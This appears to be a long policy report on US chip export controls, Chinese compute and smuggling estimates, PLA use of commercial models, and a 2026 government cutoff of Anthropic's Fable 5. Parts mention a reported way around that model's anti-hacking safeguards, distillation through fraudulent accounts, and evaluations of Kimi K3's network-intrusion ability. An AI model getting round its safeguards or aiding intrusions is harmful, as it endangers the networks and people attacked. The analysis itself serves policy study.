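The PLA has started to use commercial language models widely. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that by October 2025 dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months had called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. It also reports that defence companies had won contracts to build AI tools for the armed forces. McFaul and Bresnick found a request for a system that used DeepSeek to command groups of uncrewed vehicles, in addition to the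 one concerning "psychological attack". The request for "intelligent penetration" came from a unit in Anhui Province that wanted DeepSeek and other models built into a cyber range, a network on which hackers train.

DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia's chips, so McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing Chinese developers will also slow the PLA. This is the best military argument for controls on large quantities of chips, because a developer cannot hide or replace thousands of chips as easily as a laboratory can hide or replace sixteen. The shortage is affecting Chinese developers. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

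One gap in the argument is that some Chinese models no longer depend on American chips. Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on domestic chips, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devoted an annex of its November report on Chinese AI to Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force.

The PLA can also download models from anywhere. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s asked to run "DeepSeek-70B". This is almost certainly a version of Llama, a model published by the American company Meta, which DeepSeek retrained on answers from its own R1 model. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an earlier Llama into a military chatbot. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta could not enforce it in China.

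Chip controls therefore can't set the PLA back further than the best model anyone publishes. At present, that model is usually Chinese, so slowing Chinese developers should still set the PLA back somewhat. The controls would have less effect if American companies published equally good models. The House committee recommends that the United States build an American alternative to China's open-weight models, and the PLA could download that too.

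How much a delay matters depends on the use. A model far smaller than DeepSeek's best was enough for the signature laboratory, so getting the next one six months late might hardly affect its work. A delay would matter more for the cyber range, because within a few months OpenAI went from a model that never got through AISI's hardest simulated network to one that always did.

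## Do the controls slow Chinese AI, and at what cost?

Chip controls can hold back the PLA's AI only if they hold back the Chinese developers whose models it uses. The controls have clearly left China with much less compute than it would otherwise have bought. Their effect on Chinese models is harder to establish, because the best ones trail American models by only about half a year, and nobody can observe how good they would have been with more chips.

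### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese companies import AI chips legally, buy Chinese ones, buy smuggled ones, or rent chips located in other countries. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, adds up all four sources in H100-equivalents and gives its estimates as 90% confidence ranges.

| Source | Median estimate | Range | Main evidence |
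|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales figures from Nvidia and AMD |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Makers' reported shipments, about three-quarters of them Huawei's by computing power |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulations based on known cases |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Known data centres, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
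| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because public companies report their sales. However, H100-equivalents can understate a chip's usefulness. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which run trained models well but count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

A second ChinaTalk writer also arrived at about 2.8 million, based on the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and serve their models. He admits to a lot of guesswork, so the match is only mildly reassuring.

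By October 2026 the Institute for Progress put the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and forecast 8.8 million for 2027. According to Mint, it attributed 24% of the 2026 supply to renting and 22% to smuggling, or about 1 million each. Its total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because China had more time to add chips, and partly because ChinaTalk's count of smuggled chips stops at the end of 2025.

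China's AI computing power reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, up 146% in a year, according to Liu Wenqiang of a Chinese government institute that studies the information industry. If this refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the usual Chinese convention, it equals the computing power of about 2.6 million H100s. The Institute for Progress's figures imply about 3.6 million inside China. The official count may be lower partly because operators of smuggled chips have little reason to report them.

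### Counting chips that nobody declares

The median smuggling estimate that Feith cited to the Senate came from Epoch AI. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That total would be about a third of the compute inside China.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two counts. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate channels or went missing in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. Its median guess, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of the smuggling, but it allows for rates from 10% to 80%.

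The estimated number of smuggled chips depends heavily on the share of the trade that investigators are assumed to catch. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged chips really arrived. The total would be 600,000 if investigators catch a quarter of the trade, 1.5 million if they catch 10%, and under 190,000 if they catch 80%.

The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number each sells. Reporters found dozens of dealers, and Epoch AI assumes that each sells from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first. The two estimates are not fully independent, because some of the same cases appear in both.

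Epoch AI's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are much faster than H100s. Their estimates of the number of chips are closer.

Trade records provide a rough check on smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest smuggling case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. Kondi (2026) also traced shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia in *Covert Compute*.

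### Chips rented abroad

Cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, so estimates of it vary even more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of about 9 million. The upper bound is high because American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, and outsiders can rule out only the compute that American AI developers are known to use.

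ChinaTalk estimated in April that rented chips made up more than a third of Chinese compute, and lowered the estimate to about a fifth in November after building a new model of that compute. Rented chips matter more for training because they sit in large clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they still make up a third of the compute that China can use for frontier training, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. By contrast, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Cottier's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

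It now looks as though Chinese developers can train large models on chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk doubted this in April because of the delay in sending signals overseas, but the delay between Beijing and Malaysia hardly matters if all the chips doing the training are in Malaysia. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of training on Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. China cannot buy Blackwells legally, so the developers must have rented them or used smuggled ones.

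### Huawei and the shortage of memory

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's computing output would therefore be under 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which dates from 2022.

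Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI thinks that half of the company's chips this year use a slower, cheaper kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. These chips are better suited to reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, than to writing the answer, which depends on fast memory. Another 430,000 chips use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or had smuggled in earlier. Only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. CXMT, the main Chinese producer, can use only a fifth of its output of one recent type, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

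If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output, because its chips would by then be much weaker than Nvidia's.

Other estimates of Chinese output are lower. In January, *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put China's 2026 production at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, which have the same processing power as H100s. One of the two forecasts behind that figure assumed that high-bandwidth memory would limit all production. Huawei partly avoided that limit with its 750,000 slower-memory chips, which add about 375,000 H100-equivalents and account for most of the difference. The Institute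 for Progress's estimate of 1–2%, which Feith cited, compares Huawei with all American production, not only Nvidia's. All of these estimates put Huawei far behind Nvidia.

### Licensed chips

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released data in November showing that the Trump administration approved exports of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. If all of them were H200s, they would provide about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes this year.

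Most of the H200 chips have probably not reached mainland China. Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales in its third quarter would have covered only about 80,000 chips, and it has since stopped shipping. Beijing has in effect blocked H200 imports, and Hindustan Times reports that a large number are in Hong Kong. Those chips could quickly relieve the shortage if Beijing let them in.

The House figure of 900,000 counts licences, whereas CNAS's January estimate of almost 900,000 H200-equivalents is the most that BIS's 50% limit would allow companies to sell. BIS has been stricter about chips for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to send 1.12 million H200s to Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned all the applications without acting on them.

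### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability, and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The Institute for Progress, using the same index, puts the current gap at about six and a half months.

Stanford's *AI Index* gives a very different impression, finding that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" by March 2026, as reported by The Next Web (2026). The figure comes from votes on Chatbot Arena, where the best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. The percentage means little because the rating scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

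The gap is wider on harder tests. In November the best American model scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed thinks the lag could grow to nine months.

Chinese developers mostly say that a lack of compute holds them back. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek named compute as its biggest constraint in the technical paper for its V3.2 model, and the heads of Alibaba's Qwen team and MiniMax have made similar complaints. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, is an exception. When Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

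### Why the gap is not wider

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China. McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would put the United States almost two years ahead, but its actual lead is about a third of that.

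A country's total compute does not determine the size of any one training run. American compute is divided among several large developers and their customers, while a Chinese company can concentrate its compute on one model.

Efficient design also helps Chinese developers. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so it needs far less arithmetic than a model of the same size that uses them all. Chan, a Brookings fellow who testified to Congress in April, says that limited compute and capital are among the reasons Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency and practical applications. As Amodei argued, such methods narrow the gap only until American developers adopt them.

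Distillation lets Chinese developers copy some of the benefit of American compute directly. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress calculation that the 16-fold lead would put American models about 13 months ahead without distillation, and that distillation cuts those 13 months by about half. These are modelled estimates of something nobody has observed, so they deserve less confidence than the measured gap.

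### The missing comparison

No one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, but researchers can roughly estimate how much compute China would have had. According to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese buyers took 20% of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would get 4.6 million H100-equivalents that year, as much as the Institute for Progress estimates China now has from all sources.

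That figure is probably too high, because Chinese companies also have less money. McGuire notes that American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in data centres as Chinese ones do. If Chinese companies bought chips in that proportion, they would get an eighth of Nvidia's output, or about 2.9 million H100-equivalents. But they may be spending less partly because they can't get the chips, so the true number could lie between the two figures. Both figures are more than three times what Huawei will make this year, so the controls have almost certainly cut China's compute substantially.

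The effect on models is much less certain. With more chips, China would have trained larger models, but it might also have put less effort into efficiency and distillation. Its developers would still have had less money. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so Chinese models would probably lag somewhat even without controls.

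Anthropic, an interested party, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones only through talent, loopholes and distillation. DeepSeek's complaints and signs of training on Blackwell chips support part of this. But the claim is hard to test, because a wide gap could be taken as evidence that the controls work, while a narrow one could be attributed to China getting around them.

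### What people concluded from DeepSeek

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Many people concluded that China had caught up, that frontier AI no longer needed much compute, and that the controls had failed.

Almost two years later, Chinese models are still about six months behind. The belief that compute had stopped mattering has held up worst, since DeepSeek itself says it needs more of it. The reported $6 million cost of training V3 also excluded what the company spent on chips and earlier experiments.

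DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the first rule did not cover. V3 therefore shows what a talented team could do with about 2,000 good chips, but it is weak evidence about controls that keep such chips out. DeepSeek's success was not a fluke, though, because Chinese developers have stayed within about half a year of the frontier ever since.

Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up. She thinks their fear of losing a race makes them seize on evidence that confirms that fear.

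### Early signs from the November rule

The rule on rented compute may be a better test, because it takes away a large part of China's training capacity on a known date. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that it would slow the training of the company's models and said, "It sets everyone back in China." Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, is late and may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

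These are mostly predictions. Existing data centres can still serve Chinese customers until February, so the rule can hardly be the main reason a model due that month was already late. American companies had also begun to block distillation. Chan told Lin that this would affect smaller updates first, while the loss of rented chips would affect the large training runs behind flagship models.

The rule's effect should be clearer in 2027. Paul Triolo told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on Nvidia chips overseas, while other developers also train on Chinese chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind their Chinese rivals that year, the rule will be a likely cause, but if all of them slow down together, the crackdown on distillation could explain it equally well.

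ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10% of rented compute the rule actually stops, China's frontier compute will be a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half would put it five or six months further behind. The delay to models would probably be shorter, since developers can still copy methods and distil other models. The rule's effect also depends heavily on its exemption for recommender systems. A company with a popular short-video app, probably ByteDance, provides 69% of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres serving Chinese customers in the Malaysian state of Johor.

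### Lost sales and research

American companies lose revenue because of the controls, but less than China's former share of Nvidia's sales suggests. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can replace lost Chinese sales with sales to other customers. CNAS cites the head of TSMC as saying that the company's most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, and reports that SK Hynix had sold all its high-bandwidth memory for 2026. Nvidia did lose revenue on the H20, which it had designed for China, and American companies' losses would be much larger if demand elsewhere fell.

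The November rule puts more sales at risk. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Alibaba had planned to spend even more overseas.

Huang argues that Chinese revenue pays for research on the next generation of chips. So far Nvidia shows no sign of lacking the money. Its computing output is growing quickly with almost no Chinese sales, and it says its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. The argument is stronger for American makers of chipmaking equipment, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, which earned more than a third of their revenue in China in 2024. If they lose those customers because of the controls,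 they will have less to spend on research and their Chinese competitors will have more.

### Faster investment in Chinese chips

Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, reaching a fifth in 2025, according to a broker cited by Hindustan Times. The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Beijing has also drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*).

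Chinese chipmakers can hold a large share of a market that both governments have closed to Nvidia without supplying many chips. Huawei already sells everything it can make, so more orders will not produce more chips until Chinese factories have better machines and more memory. In the short term, the controls therefore deprive China of more compute than they encourage it to make. By 2030, however, the revenue from these sales could matter a great deal to Chinese chip production.

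Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* shows how much the outcome depends on those factories. The research firm estimates that strict enforcement would widen the American lead in compute from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. By 2030 the lead would be 17-fold if China struggled to expand its chip production, but only fivefold if it succeeded. Rhodium's ratios are lower than the Institute for Progress's 16-fold lead because they compare all compute, not just training compute. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, Rhodium expects the lead to shrink to between threefold and fivefold by 2030. Strict controls keep a larger lead in each case, but if China expanded its production, it would undo most of their gains since 2027.

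### Strain with other countries

Companies have spent more than $30 billion on data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, many of them for Chinese customers. The operators must now get licences or find other tenants. A day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of the Dubai company Damac gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier, according to Mint. Some American companies may benefit if operators short of customers cut their prices.

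Governments also object to the controls on principle. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that foreign governments and industry groups have resisted the Remote Access Security Act, the pending bill on rented computing. They have some reason to, since a Malaysian company that followed every rule when it bought its chips can now lose its main customer because of a decision in Washington.

### Enforcement

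In March 2026 American prosecutors charged the co-founder of Supermicro, a Californian server maker, and two other people associated with the company over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth reached China. When an American export-control officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to check the servers, people there showed him dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones. The case has not come to trial.

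Officers often arrange such visits with the sites in advance, which gives smugglers time to prepare. In 2025 there were only eight of these officers worldwide, with one covering all of Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, and could have 65 a year later if Congress provides the money.

Enforcement can take years, as it did with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI used in its estimate. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 reached China. American authorities investigated for more than two years, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce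 Department had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS.

Tracking the chips themselves would make enforcement less dependent on warehouse visits. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software to show which country a chip is in, but the software was optional, and a smuggler would decline it. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it had deployed tracking technology. It has opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks and reports of diversion. According to Reuters, Congress may include the measure in the defence bill it is expected to pass in December.

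## Can AI models themselves be embargoed?

A trained model is harder to stop at a border than a crate of servers because it is a file. At one byte per weight, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a copy works as well as the original. Most people who use a leading American model never have its file. They send questions to the developer's servers, so only text crosses the border. A rival can collect the answers in bulk and use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation.

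The US government has tried to control model weights and, separately, access to models as a service. It never enforced the control on weights, and the control on access lasted 18 days.

### Weights on the control list

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, if training it had taken more than 10^26 operations. About 39,000 H100s running at a third of their peak speed could perform that many operations in three months. BIS would have refused licences by default for countries outside the top tier of allies. It reasoned that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and that nobody could then stop copies from spreading.

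BIS exempted open-weight models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since anyone planning harm could download the better model instead. Every strong open release would therefore have freed some closed models from control. BIS did not restrict ordinary use, so a customer in India could have kept using the most advanced models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

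This kind of rule restricts companies that want to store their weights in foreign data centres. It does not directly stop thieves, who would not apply for a licence, although BIS would have required companies to tighten security as a condition of storing weights abroad. Morrison Foerster notes that the entry for weights stayed on the control list, unenforced, until BIS deleted it in November 2026.

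### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter that immediately required it to have a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or the more specialised Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

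Officials acted after a researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said the method gave people a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

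The government may have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the department lifted both controls on 30 June, and returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk.

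The order was a crude embargo because Americans lost access to the models along with everyone else. It worked better as pressure on an American company, which gave the government much of what it wanted in under three weeks.

### Is a conversation an export?

The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds, which lawyers at Mayer Brown explain on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

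BIS often uses such private letters, and used one to stop sales of the H20 in 2025. But the breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department used a regulation about the spies of a few countries to ban every foreigner in the world, including Canadians. It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had taken the opposite position in its old advisory opinions on cloud services.

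*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers whether the export would be the model's weights, its answers or access to the running model. The weights are the easiest to fit into export law, but customers never receive them, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Some answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for building hacking tools, for example. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if the company's filters did not work. Access is the hardest to fit, because the user sees only the model's replies.

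The department could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the model, since a user who asks enough questions can rebuild part of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run it as object code, which is mostly unreadable to people. An engineer can, with much effort, work back from object code to something like the source, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make that an export, it is difficult to see why it should make access to a chatbot one. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still require a licence.

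Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later the department lifted the order the company was challenging. The question of whether the department has this power will arise again if the government sends another such letter.

### A review that developers may find hard to refuse

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary testing. According to Compliance Week, the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's cyber defence agency, to design a framework under which developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to a new model before its release.

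*License to Model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, questions how voluntary this can be when the government has just used export controls on a company that refused a request. OpenAI did not refuse, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, calling this a short-term step. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* describes the result as a de facto licensing regime. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was declining to release information about the framework.

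So developers do not know what finding would lead to a ban. Hoefer distinguishes two possible standards. The government could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that existing models do not, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if existing models have it too. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied on the narrower standard. A serious argument for the broader one is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. It would also be easier to apply, since officials would not have to survey every rival model. But it could cover nearly every frontier model, and it would lead the government to withhold abilities that foreigners can already download.

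### Learning from the answers

Distillation works, as DeepSeek showed with its retrained version of Llama. The dispute is over whether Chinese developers have also trained on answers from American models whose terms of use forbid it.

Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has repeatedly accused DeepSeek and others of extracting its models' abilities through systematic questioning. In February 2026 the company alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek.

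A developer can see which accounts sent the questions and can often link them by their internet addresses. It cannot see what the customer did with the answers, and outsiders cannot check the totals without the developer's logs. A Chinese model identifying itself as ChatGPT doesn't prove much either, because the web contains many of ChatGPT's answers and any developer that trains on web pages will pick some up.

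If each of the 16 million answers were 1,000 tokens long, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is too few to replace ordinary training, but they could teach a finished model particular skills for which good examples are scarce, such as writing code or using other programs. This is consistent with the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation closes part, but not all, of the gap between the two countries.

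A ban based on nationality would not have stopped the distillers Anthropic describes, who had already lied about their identities. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reviewed four export-control bills in July 2026. None of them targets distillation, though Feith has asked Congress for a bill that does. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, comes closest because it would cover remote use of controlled technology, but BIS has since taken model weights off its control list. For now, American developers mostly have to protect themselves by closing suspicious accounts.

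### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 came back, and said it would publish the model's 2.8 trillion weights by the end of the month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's hacking ability and published the results on 23 July. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
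|---|---|---|
| Full control of the attacked program, out of 41 recent flaws in a browser component | None | About 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete intrusions in ten attempts on that network | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The browser flaws come from ExploitBench, a benchmark that also gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the previous best open-weight model. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

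One success in ten is weak evidence, since the true rate could be under 1% or over 40%. The average number of steps completed is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had averaged 16 steps on AISI's 32-step test, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind on this measure. Kimi K3 was further behind at taking full control of a program, which it never did and the closed models did about half the time.

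An embargo on closed models can deny a rival only the abilities that published models lack. In July 2026 published models lacked a substantial ability to exploit new flaws, and denying a rival that ability for a few months might have been worthwhile. An embargo could not deny the ability to break into a weakly defended network, because anyone with enough chips could soon download a model that sometimes did so. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 chips. Sixty-four H100s would provide about a twelfth of the computing power that a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

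This is why Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Slowing the spread is more realistic, and restricting chips is still the best way to do it. Moonshot may have to release major models much less often if it loses the chips it rents abroad, and no American order about Claude would have that effect.

Washington could also restrict what Americans do with Chinese models. In July, after reports that it was considering this, an association writing for 179 founders and companies protested, as did a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. The second group argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to prepare for attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models and compete with the Chinese ones, were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week.

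### What allies concluded

French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. CEPA, a Washington think tank, said the shutdown had hurt the people who defend computer networks. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI instead, the outcome Sacks and Huang wanted to avoid.

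Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks these reactions go too far. In *The Anthropic episode*, he writes that the order may have reflected a genuine security concern and that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost access too. But the partial exemption restored access to selected American organisations first, so a European hospital or bank still has reason to worry about how long it would wait to regain access next time.

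Almost no country can build a national rival. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3–5 billion, and a competitor would have to keep replacing it. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70% of the national AI projects it tracks have a foreign partner, usually an American one, so many of these projects change how a country depends on American technology but don't end that dependence.

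Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to make sure they can use good models and leave the training of frontier ones to others. Essential services should have at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and an open-weight model in reserve. The weights should be stored on domestic computers, and operators should practise switching to the reserve model. They estimate that these computers would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also want allies to negotiate published criteria for any future cutoff, advance consultation and exemptions for themselves. Finally, they want Washington to keep allied cyber defence agencies connected even when it cuts off the general public.

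They cite satellite navigation as a warning. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, a close ally, still paid for its own system, Galileo. Most countries could not afford to build an equivalent for frontier AI, which makes the negotiated guarantees more important.

A country with an open-weight reserve could keep running the models it has stored but could lose access to new versions. The best open models are mostly Chinese, and Beijing, which blocked the sale of Manus, could tell its companies to stop publishing them. CEPA argues that no country can suddenly ban an open model, but that is true only of weights a government has already stored.
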